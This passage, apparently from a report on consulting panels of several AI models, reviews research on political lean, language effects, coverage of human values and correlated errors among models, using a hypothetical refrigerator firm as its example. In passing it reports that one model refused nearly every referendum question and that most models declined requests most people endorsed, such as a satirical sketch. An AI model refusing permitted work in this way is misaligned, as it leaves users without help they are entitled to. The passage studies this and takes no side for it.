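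Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, found clear differences. They asked 19 models, in the six official languages of the United Nations, to "tell me about" each of 3,991 political figures, as an ordinary user might. The same model then read its description in a new conversation and rated the writer's likely attitude to the person, from very negative to very positive. This avoids asking a model for its opinions directly, which tends to give unstable answers.

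Western models rated figures associated with equality, minority rights and human rights more favourably than models from Arabic-speaking countries did. The researchers also compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The two groups differed in language as well as developer's country, so the comparison shows the combined effect of both.

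*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found almost the opposite. The study gave 66 models from five countries a Swiss election questionnaire in German and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 were in a narrow area left of centre, and the developer's country made no detectable difference. The leading models of 19 families agreed with one another more closely than politicians in the same party did. Barmettler calls this a "diversity illusion", meaning that a market with many developers does not necessarily offer many political views.

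But the leftward lean depended on the type of question. Barmettler also gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to answer yes or no. One refused nearly every time. The other eight had agreed with the Social Democrats more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, by 4 percentage points, but they agreed with Die Mitte more on the referendums, by 22 points. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted on the referendums.

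Barmettler suggests that the models support progressive principles in general but become cautious about specific changes. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at almost the same rate. The change of format may explain part of the shift, because the questionnaire offered four answers and the referendums only two. But the referendums also showed differences between models that had answered the questionnaire similarly. In German, Llama voted yes on 65% of the proposals and Grok on 6%. Asking about specific decisions is therefore a better way to see how models differ than asking about general principles.

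Buyl and colleagues' findings are probably compatible with Barmettler's, because the two studies asked about different things. A Chinese model can answer a question about a Swiss minimum wage much as an American one does, and still describe a Hong Kong activist less warmly. If so, the developer's country matters most on subjects in which its government has a strong interest. The refrigerator firm might learn more from adding a Chinese model to its panel when it considers buying compressors from Taiwan than when it reviews its parental leave.

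### How the language of the question changes the answer

The same model can also take different positions in different languages. In Barmettler's referendum test, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the proposals, but Mistral's model did so on only 50%.

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) tested five models on the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives an economic score and a social score. Lower economic scores are further left. All five models were on the economic left in English, Spanish and French, but their scores changed with the language. GPT-3.5, an old model, went from −5.7 in English to −0.9 in French, while the newer GPT-5.2 went from −5.7 to −7.4. Of the ten possible pairs of models, four or five changed order when the researchers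 switched from English to Spanish or French, though some models were so close that their order meant little. Poor translation does not seem to be the main cause, since 12 of the 13 clearest shifts remained when the researchers used new translations.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used the same questionnaire on seven open models in 14 languages and found significant differences between languages in every model. In one model, 53 of the 91 pairs of languages differed on social questions. Larger models generally gave more left-wing and libertarian answers, but in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian the shift was often smaller or in another direction. However, Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite Weeber and colleagues, who used statements from voting-advice websites in five Western European languages and found very few differences.

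*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of changing the language and changing the model. Eleven models wrote roughly 74,000 passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model argued for a position, argued against it and wrote neutrally. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between that model's own two extremes. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in this neutral point, topic for 26% and choice of model for 12%. The models also tended to shift in the same way from language to language, so the average of ten models helped predict the eleventh.

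Systematic variation was only 12% of the total, though. The other 88% came from differences between passages by the same model on the same topic and in the same language, mostly because the requests were worded differently. The choice of model therefore explained about 1.4% of all the variation (12% of 12%), and language about 7.5%. Model choice mattered far more in the study of creative tasks described earlier, so this result may be specific to political writing.

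Changing models did not remove the imbalance between paired passages arguing for and against the same position either. A judge model rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven, usually because the supporting passage was more helpful. The imbalance was worst on gender, immigration and climate change in all 11 models. Other judge models rated fewer pairs uneven, but on the same topics and in the same direction.

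An organisation should therefore use one language when it compares models. If the refrigerator firm's London office asks A in English and its agent in Hanoi asks B in Vietnamese, a difference between the answers may come from the language rather than the models. The firm could also ask A the same question in both languages, which might expose an assumption that four models share in English. These studies tested political subjects, so it is unknown whether language matters as much for investment advice.

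### Differing from one another and covering human views

Models can disagree with one another and still leave out views that many people hold. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, gave the same ten dilemmas to 1,649 American adults and 23 models from six families. Each dilemma set two of five values against each other: safety, helpfulness, honesty, equity and autonomy, which here means respecting the user's own choice. In one, a user with few savings and no other job has had a bad day at work and wants a resignation letter. The study counts writing it at once as autonomy, and first going through the user's finances and alternatives as helpfulness.

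People answered each dilemma twice, with the options in a different order, and the researchers kept only consistent choices. They tested the models the same way, with 21 wordings of each dilemma. The table shows six of the ten.

| Dilemma | What most people chose | People | Model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation letter after a bad day | Discuss the decision first | 64.1% | 98.4% |
| Patient replacing chemotherapy with an alternative treatment | State the evidence against it first | 61.8% | 99.1% |
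| Satirical sketch that uses male stereotypes | Write it as requested | 74.4% | 30.2% |
| Powerful drone, said to be for disaster relief | Help with the full design | 54.8% | 14.2% |
| Student paper on racial gaps in education | Include the contested research | 56.5% | 14.7% |
| Loan system that rejects more people from poor areas | Keep the limits based on risk | 57.5% | 38.6% |

The models were often more one-sided than people. Human majorities ranged from 52% to 74%. Most model answers matched the human majority in five dilemmas, and in four of those, 87% to 99% did. Mitic and colleagues say that the models opposed the human majority in three dilemmas (the sketch, the drone and the student paper), but their figures show that the models also opposed it in the loan system dilemma. Model answers were almost evenly split in another dilemma, about a journalist investigating a drug company,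 where 48.3% matched the human majority.

Some one-sidedness is to be expected. If 62% of people prefer one answer and every model gives that more popular answer, each model may be giving reasonable advice, but a user who consults all 23 will not learn from them that more than a third of people would choose differently.

The results for autonomy show that models can differ from one another without covering the range of human views. The researchers measured the weight of each value as its share of a respondent's consistent choices. For autonomy, the models ranged from 0% for GPT-5 to 16% for an earlier Claude Opus model, so a user comparing those two could see a difference. Yet 60% of people gave autonomy more weight than any model did. No model put autonomy or helpfulness first, although 37% of people did.

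Mitic and colleagues estimate that the models cover about 2% of the range of human priorities. That figure sounds more extreme than it is, partly because it measures a volume in four dimensions. The models' spread is about 39% of people's in each dimension, and 0.39⁴ is about 0.02. The estimate also compares 23 models with 1,649 people, and the larger group will include more unusual views. When the researchers compared the models with 23 randomly chosen people and measured both equally precisely, the models' range was still narrower, at about 23% of the people's, with a wide margin of error.

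The range of values across models may be shrinking on autonomy. In five of the six families, all except Grok, the newest model tested gave autonomy less weight than the oldest. Most of the decline came from the resignation letter and the satirical sketch, where little is at risk, so greater caution about dangerous requests does not explain it. The study covers only Americans, ten dilemmas and models with no special instructions. An organisation could tell one model to put the user's choice first, but Mitic and colleagues did not test how much such instructions would widen the range.

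Suppose the refrigerator firm asks its panel how to move assembly to Vietnam. The four models' answers might differ on redundancy pay, retraining and notice periods, and the board could usefully debate all three. But all four might still be based on the assumption that the decision belongs to management. Some workers may think they should have a vote, and the firm would have to ask them to find out.

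## How much agreement proves when errors are shared

When all four models give the refrigerator firm the same answer, the director will trust it more. How much more trust is justified depends on whether the models tend to be wrong about the same things. Their agreement is very strong evidence if their errors are unrelated, but if they share most of their errors, asking four models is little better than asking one.

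### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for trusting a majority goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it covers a group choosing between two options by majority vote. The theorem assumes that the voters are competent, meaning that each has the same probability of being right and this probability is above one half. It also assumes that they are independent, meaning that one voter's being wrong makes it no more or less likely that another is wrong. Under these conditions, adding voters (while keeping their number odd) makes the majority more likely to be right, and the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right.

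If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, which is worse than one voter.

Unanimity is even stronger evidence if the voters are independent. Nine independent voters who are each right 70% of the time will all be right in about 4% of cases (0.7⁹) and all be wrong in about 0.002% (0.3⁹), so a unanimous verdict would be wrong only about once in 2,000 times. But if eight of the voters copied the ninth, every verdict would be unanimous and 30% of them would be wrong. Language models can have this problem without copying one another, because they may have learned the same error from the same web pages.

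### False agreement between two models

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out what happens between those two extremes. They call it "false agreement" when two models accept the same false claim. Suppose the director asks models A and B to check the claims in a consultant's report on Vietnam. A accepts a share p₁ of the false claims, and B accepts a share p₂. If their errors are independent, the share of false claims that both accept is p₁ × p₂.

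To allow for shared errors, give each model a score of 1 when it accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both models are wrong, so the average of that product is the false-agreement rate. The covariance of the scores is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

covariance = false-agreement rate − p₁ × p₂

The error correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two scores. A score that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), which gives:

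false-agreement rate = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1−p₁)) × √(p₂(1−p₂))

If both error rates are 10%, each standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. With independent errors, 1% of false claims get past both models. With ρ = 0.3, which is close to the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of open models, 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 3.7% get past both. B then catches 63% of A's errors instead of 90%.

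The false-agreement rate can't exceed the lower of the two error rates, because the models can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is. In this example the limit is 10%, which the models reach when ρ = 1 and B therefore misses every error A makes. If B's error rate were 5%, the limit would be 5% and ρ could not rise above about 0.69.

But the director doesn't know which claims are false, and sees only those that both models accepted. The share of these that are false depends on how accurate the report was to begin with. The table assumes that each model accepts 10% of false claims and rejects 10% of true ones, and that ρ is the same for both kinds of error.

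| True claims in the report | False among those A accepts | False among those both accept, independent errors | False among those both accept, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 30.8% | 4.7% | 15.0% |

In the middle row, for example, both models accept 3.7% of the false claims and 83.7% of the true ones when ρ = 0.3. Since there are equal numbers of true and false claims, the false share of the claims both models accept is 3.7 / (3.7 + 83.7) = 4.2%. The second model helps in every row, even with correlated errors, but a director who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining false claims by a factor of more than three.

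Real models can do much worse than this. Gorbett and colleagues gave 15 open models pairs of opposite claims, one true and one false, and corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. When two models accepted the same claim, the typical share of cases in which that claim was false ranged from 8% to 37% across three sets of questions. It was below 3% on a set of simple factual statements.

A firm can also find some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking models about opposite claims. The director could ask A and B separately whether Vietnamese shops keep a refrigerator for more than eight years on average, and whether they keep one for eight years or less. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because only one claim can be true. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the director can't tell their answers from correct ones. The method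 therefore gives only a minimum rate of shared errors, which was between 2% and 11% on those three sets of questions.

### Why separate development does not secure independence

The models on the panel may share errors even though rival companies built them. When software engineers developed N-version programming in the 1970s and 1980s, they assumed that programs written separately would have unrelated errors. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output.

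Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate work is not enough. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. For each input, let θ be the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. If two randomly chosen programmers work without any contact, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ². Over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ², which is larger than the square of the average:

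chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally hard. Suppose that programs never fail on half of all inputs and fail 20% of the time on the other half. Each program then fails on 10% of inputs overall. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1% of inputs. They actually fail together on 2% (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2), because all the failures come from the same half of the inputs.

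This corresponds to ρ = 0.11. The correlation rises as the failures become more concentrated. For example, each program might still fail on 10% of inputs overall, but with all the failures coming from 27% of inputs, each of which causes a failure 37% of the time. Two programs would then both fail on 3.7% of all inputs, as in the earlier example with ρ = 0.3, even though neither programmer has influenced the other.

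Condorcet's theorem also offers less assurance when some questions are harder than others. On an input that most programmers get wrong, a majority vote is more likely to fail than a single program, and adding more programs makes failure even more likely. As a panel of models grows, its accuracy will therefore approach the share of questions that most models get right, which may be well below 100%. For the refrigerator firm, a hard question might be about a Vietnamese regulation that few English-language web pages describe correctly.

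Using different methods can reduce joint failures where working separately does not. Littlewood and Miller showed this in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, which extended the theory to programs that teams develop in deliberately different ways. In the example above, suppose the second team used a method that failed only on inputs that the first team's method handled perfectly. Each program would still fail on 10% of inputs, but the two would never fail together. A firm might get closer to this by checking a model's answer with a Vietnamese customs broker than by adding another model that learned from similar text.

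### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile against a possible threat. Once each program had passed 200 tests, they ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

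Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared failures occurred across both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought the instructions were clear and that these were mistakes people tend to make on difficult parts of a problem.

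Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several former students criticised the experiment. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, that the programs were tested too little, and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. They also pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. Researchers in a later NASA-led experiment, including one of the critics, used a method close to the one the critics recommended, and they also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

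That reply seems convincing on independence, but voting can still help, and Knight and Leveson never argued otherwise. In their data, the average failure rate fell from about 700 per million inputs for one program to 40 per million for a majority of three. The individual failure rates imply that it would have fallen to about 1 per million if the programs had failed independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task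 called for the smallest circle containing them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with most of the coding tools.

Majority voting still reduced failures. The average number fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, and the maximum fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed the errors of unusually bad programs, but it couldn't remove an error that two of the three programs shared.

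### The effective number of votes

For a panel of more than two models, the effective number of votes summarises the shared errors in one figure. It is how many independent voters would provide as much information as the panel. The formula comes from survey sampling, where a researcher learns less from interviewing several members of one household than from interviewing the same number of strangers.

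Suppose that the k models on a panel have errors with the same variance v, and that φ is the average of ρ over all pairs of models. The variance of the panel's average error is v × (1 + (k−1)φ) / k. For n independent models it would be v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

For four models with φ = 0.3, this is 4/1.9, or about 2.1 votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation cannot raise the number above 1/φ, about 3.3 here.

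*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine judge models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges answered 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose between two possible explanations of events. In RewardBench, they chose the better of two chatbot answers.

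| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges supplied 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five judges supplied 1.96, so the other four added very little. The majority beat the best single judge by a negligible 0.2 percentage points on MNLI and did worse than the best single judge on the other three datasets. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised φ to 0.456. Reasoning similarly made repeated runs of one Qwen model more likely to share a wrong answer.

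All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI questions, and 90.9% of these unanimous answers were correct. Kohli estimates that only about 0.02% would have been wrong, not 9.1%, if the judges' errors had been independent. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than divided ones, for which the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. A firm could reasonably examine divided answers first, but it would be unwise to stop checking unanimous ones.

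### Beating the average judge and beating the best one

An earlier study, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), seems to point the other way. It compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models from different developers at judging whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. On all three sets of questions, the panel agreed with human raters more closely than GPT-4 did, and more closely than its own members did on average. The panel also beat its best member on two of the three sets, but only slightly, with kappa scores (which correct for chance agreement) of 0.763 against 0.749 and 0.906 against 0.902.

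These results are compatible with the nine-judge study, because the average judge is much easier to beat than the best one. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the majority's 72.0% was an improvement on choosing a judge at random. Choosing the best judge requires questions with known answers, and the best judge on one task may not be the best on another. In the study by Verga and colleagues, Anthropic's Haiku was the best judge on two of the three sets of questions, and Cohere's Command R was the best on the other. A firm that can't test its models on suitable questions may therefore do better with a panel, even if one member it can't identify would have done just as well alone.

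### What counts as an error

For MNLI and SNLI, Kohli counted a judge as wrong whenever it disagreed with the most common answer among 100 people. The questions came from a collection by Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, who chose them because only three of the five original annotators had agreed on the majority answer. On such ambiguous questions, a judge counted as wrong may just have given the same answer as a large minority of people. When all nine judges were wrong on MNLI, an average of 35% of people had given the panel's answer. The 9.1% error rate for unanimous answers therefore partly measures disagreement with majority opinion.

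Ambiguity can also make errors look more correlated, for the reason that Eckhardt and Lee gave. Some questions divide people more than others, so even people who answer independently will tend to depart from the majority on the same ones. Kohli simulated this by drawing ten human answers at random for each MNLI question. The ten answers amounted to 5.8 effective votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08, far below the models' 0.391. The nine models still had only 2.67 effective votes on the MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. Ambiguous questions therefore don't seem to explain most of the correlation. However, all four datasets offer a fixed choice of answers and are quite unlike a request for strategic advice.

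*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that a much larger panel did little better. On the same three collections of human answers, 32 models supplied only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes by the same measure. But the number depends on what one wants from the panel. It was equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people in how closely the models' split of opinion matched people's, and to 4.2 to 6.5 people in how varied the models' departures from human opinion were.

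The last measure is probably the most relevant to a director who wants to find different assumptions rather than count votes, although a varied panel can still give a poor picture of what people think. The measure also helps in choosing a panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them, which raised the measure of variety by 25–56% and made the majority slightly more accurate. The judges they removed ranked in the top six of 32 for accuracy, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. So adding a weaker model can improve a panel more than adding another strong one that makes the same mistakes as the rest.

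## How alike the errors of different developers' models are

A firm that buys from four developers wants to know whether their models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On the multiple-choice tests, it counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models agree on most questions by both being right, so their overall agreement reveals little about their mistakes.

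Two of the three datasets came from public leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores. The one from Stanford's Helm leaderboard contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options each. The one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, contains 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The table shows how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and what raised that rate.

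| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement if both chose a wrong option at random | 33% | 13% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +2 points | +7 points |
| Effect of having the same architecture | not tested | +8 points |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +14 points | +5 points |

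Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random. On Helm, the models' accuracy mattered much more than whether they shared a developer. When both were wrong, two models from different developers would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 52% of the time if each was one standard deviation less accurate.

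Better models can still share fewer errors in total, because they are wrong less often. If two weak models are both wrong on the same 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 52% of those, they share a wrong answer on 10.4% of all questions. If two strong models are both wrong on the same 10% and give the same wrong answer on 74% of those, they share one on 7.4%. However, comparing the strong models' answers exposes a smaller proportion of the questions that both get wrong.

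For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves and counted the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. The errors of two models from different developers typically had a correlation of about 0.65. Having the same developer made no clear difference, but more accurate models again had more similar errors. People can reasonably disagree about a résumé, so some of these "errors" may be differences of opinion.

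Two models on Helm, Google's Text-Unicorn and Palmyra X v3 from the company Writer, made almost identical errors. They were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A firm that put both on its panel would have paid for a second model that added almost nothing to the check.

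### Effects on judge models and hiring

Kim and colleagues then simulated the practical effects of shared errors. In the first simulation, one model judged the others, using its own answers as the answer key. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, often by more when they came from its own developer.

Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and another model on 70%, and both are wrong on 15%. They are then both right on 65%. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the judge marks another 9% of the model's answers as correct, and the model scores 74% instead of 70%. If they gave the same wrong answer to only a third of those questions, the model would score 70%, its true accuracy. A model better than the judge can instead score below its true accuracy, because the judge marks it down wherever it is right and the judge is wrong,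 so even a perfect model would score only 80%.

The second simulation used the résumé ratings to imitate a job market. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants in its own ranking. If 20 firms ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuitable, and this version sets no limit on how many interviews one person can have.

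The results differed when jobs were limited, much as Hedden and Raghavan's argument about scarcity suggests. Kim and colleagues simulated 30 firms with one job each and 60 applicants. When all the firms used one model, the applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one at a firm they liked, because a person ranked highly by one firm had offers from many. Applying to 30 firms instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms ranked people at random.

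Among the markets that used language models, firms hired the best people when each used the newest model from a different developer, and the worst when all used the same model. The newest models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. A firm choosing a panel of models faces the same trade-off between accuracy and variety, and variety alone is a poor reason to include a bad model.

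### Newer models and other tasks

The models in that study are now old. The best known on Helm were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and many of the Hugging Face models were amateur adaptations of the same few base models. Newer measurements don't show that the problem has gone away.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions, which they answered from memory. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time.

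A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 0.905. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was about 0.75. But if 15 models of that accuracy made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

A firm would get more from this panel by looking for disagreements than by taking a vote, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But some models were right and others wrong on 205 of the 305 questions, and someone would have to look up the law each time to see which were right.

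Faulty questions caused a few of the shared errors. Two of the ten hardest questions asked about a government resolution that the models had not received, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Experts had missed that mistake when they reviewed the questions.

Models also make similar errors outside tests with fixed options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. The formula for effective votes gives the three models together 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 votes. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster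 is wrong in the same direction.

Models' errors overlap to a similar degree when they sort documents into categories, a routine office use. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) measured the share of documents misclassified by at least one of two models that both had misclassified. In one dataset the share averaged 52%, compared with about 13% if the errors had been unrelated. At 52%, two equally accurate models would have about two-thirds of their mistakes in common. RoBERTa, an older type of model that learns a task from labelled examples, seemed to draw the boundaries between categories differently, so a different method may help here, as it can in software.

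Asking each model again would have missed many of the shared errors in Ding's data. On a small set of 46 science questions, when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both usually chose it again on repeated runs. GPT-4.1 gave those answers in about 85% of its runs and the Claude models in about 78%.

### Pairing models from different families

Gorbett and colleagues tested, on 15 open models from five families, the usual advice to take the second model from a different family. They used probes, simple classifiers that judge from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true, rather than the models' written answers. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the false-agreement rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With a second type, the correlation fell from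 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula for false agreement shows why the gain is so small. One part of it, p₁ × p₂, does not depend on the correlation at all. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims:

same family: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.36 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 9.8%

different families: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.26 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8.2%

A reduction of more than a quarter in the correlation therefore lowers false agreement by only a sixth. Now suppose that the model from the other family is a little less accurate and accepts 26% of false claims:

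different families, less accurate partner: 0.2 × 0.26 + 0.26 × 0.4 × 0.44 = 9.8%

The entire benefit disappears. Something similar happened in the experiment. Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement still fell by only about one percentage point with the first type of probe and did not change with the second. Among models of similar size, the one-point fall was no longer statistically clear.

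Individual pairs varied far more, with false-agreement rates from 0.5% to 29%, so a firm should measure the errors of the models it is considering instead of relying on which family they belong to. The family test used probes, and written answers might give a somewhat different result. But Kim and colleagues used written answers and also found that sharing a developer had a small effect.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found no benefit from using a checker from a different model family. The errors of the larger Qwen judge were more like those of a judge from Google's Gemma family than those of the smaller Qwen judge, the opposite of what the researchers expected. A second stage of checking helped most when one model tended to withhold a verdict and the other tended to reach one, in either order. The experiment compared only six arrangements, so this pattern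 is a suggestion to test.

The way models write may be a better guide than their family. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much smaller two responses become when a program compresses them together:

distance = (size of both compressed together − size of the smaller compressed alone) / size of the larger compressed alone

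If two responses compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,700 bytes together, the distance is 0.7. If they compress to 1,500 bytes together, they share more structure and the distance is 0.5. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance expected from the responses' length and mix of characters, which they estimated by shuffling the characters and measuring again.

Pairs of models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions, after the researchers allowed for accuracy and differences in meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers had allowed for the way the models wrote. Four answers about Vietnam that make different points could therefore still come from models with the same blind spots.

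Tieman and Markou also used the measure to choose panels of five. Under majority voting, these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other panels of equal accuracy. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 against 71.6. The method's main advantage is that it doesn't require known answers to the prompts. A firm with past questions and known answers can measure shared errors on those directly.

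### Why the errors are alike

Overlapping training data is the most obvious explanation for similar errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models reproduce factual errors from their training text, although later training removes some common misconceptions.

There is indirect evidence that overlapping training data makes different developers' models alike. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked models from four families about the features of 300 writing systems. The models overestimated and underestimated the same features, with an average correlation of 0.94, and the paper attributes this to the web text that all four learned from. Other similarities between the models could produce the same pattern. The study did not test the explanation directly, which would mean training otherwise identical models on different text and seeing whether the shared errors disappeared.

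Developers may also train a model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) states that practitioners already do this with strong competitors' models. In experiments reported in *Who Taught You That?* (2025), recurring patterns in a model's text indicated fairly strongly which model's outputs it had been trained on, although comparing the wording itself was almost useless. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found a high degree of distillation in most of the models it examined. But a model can pick up another's style without its mistakes, and none of these three papers measured how many shared errors come from distillation.

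Similar later training has the weakest support of the proposed causes. Developers use similar methods to make models helpful and cautious, and this could plausibly give the models the same defaults. But the distillation study found fewer signs of copying in models that had been through later training than in base models, which suggests that this stage can also make models less alike.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) provides direct evidence that accuracy and shared errors are correlated. It sorted 130 models into five groups by performance and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The mistakes were more similar in the more capable groups, as Kim and colleagues also found. Comparing models from different developers was meant to exclude the effects of distillation, but it can't fully exclude them if one developer trains on a rival's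 outputs.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) found exceptions to this pattern when it tested 12 models on questions that require common sense, such as noticing that a plan lacks something it needs. The models fell into two clusters. The weaker open models shared the most failures in one, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently the least like the rest in the other. A strong model can therefore still make unusual errors, and a firm would have to test it to find out.

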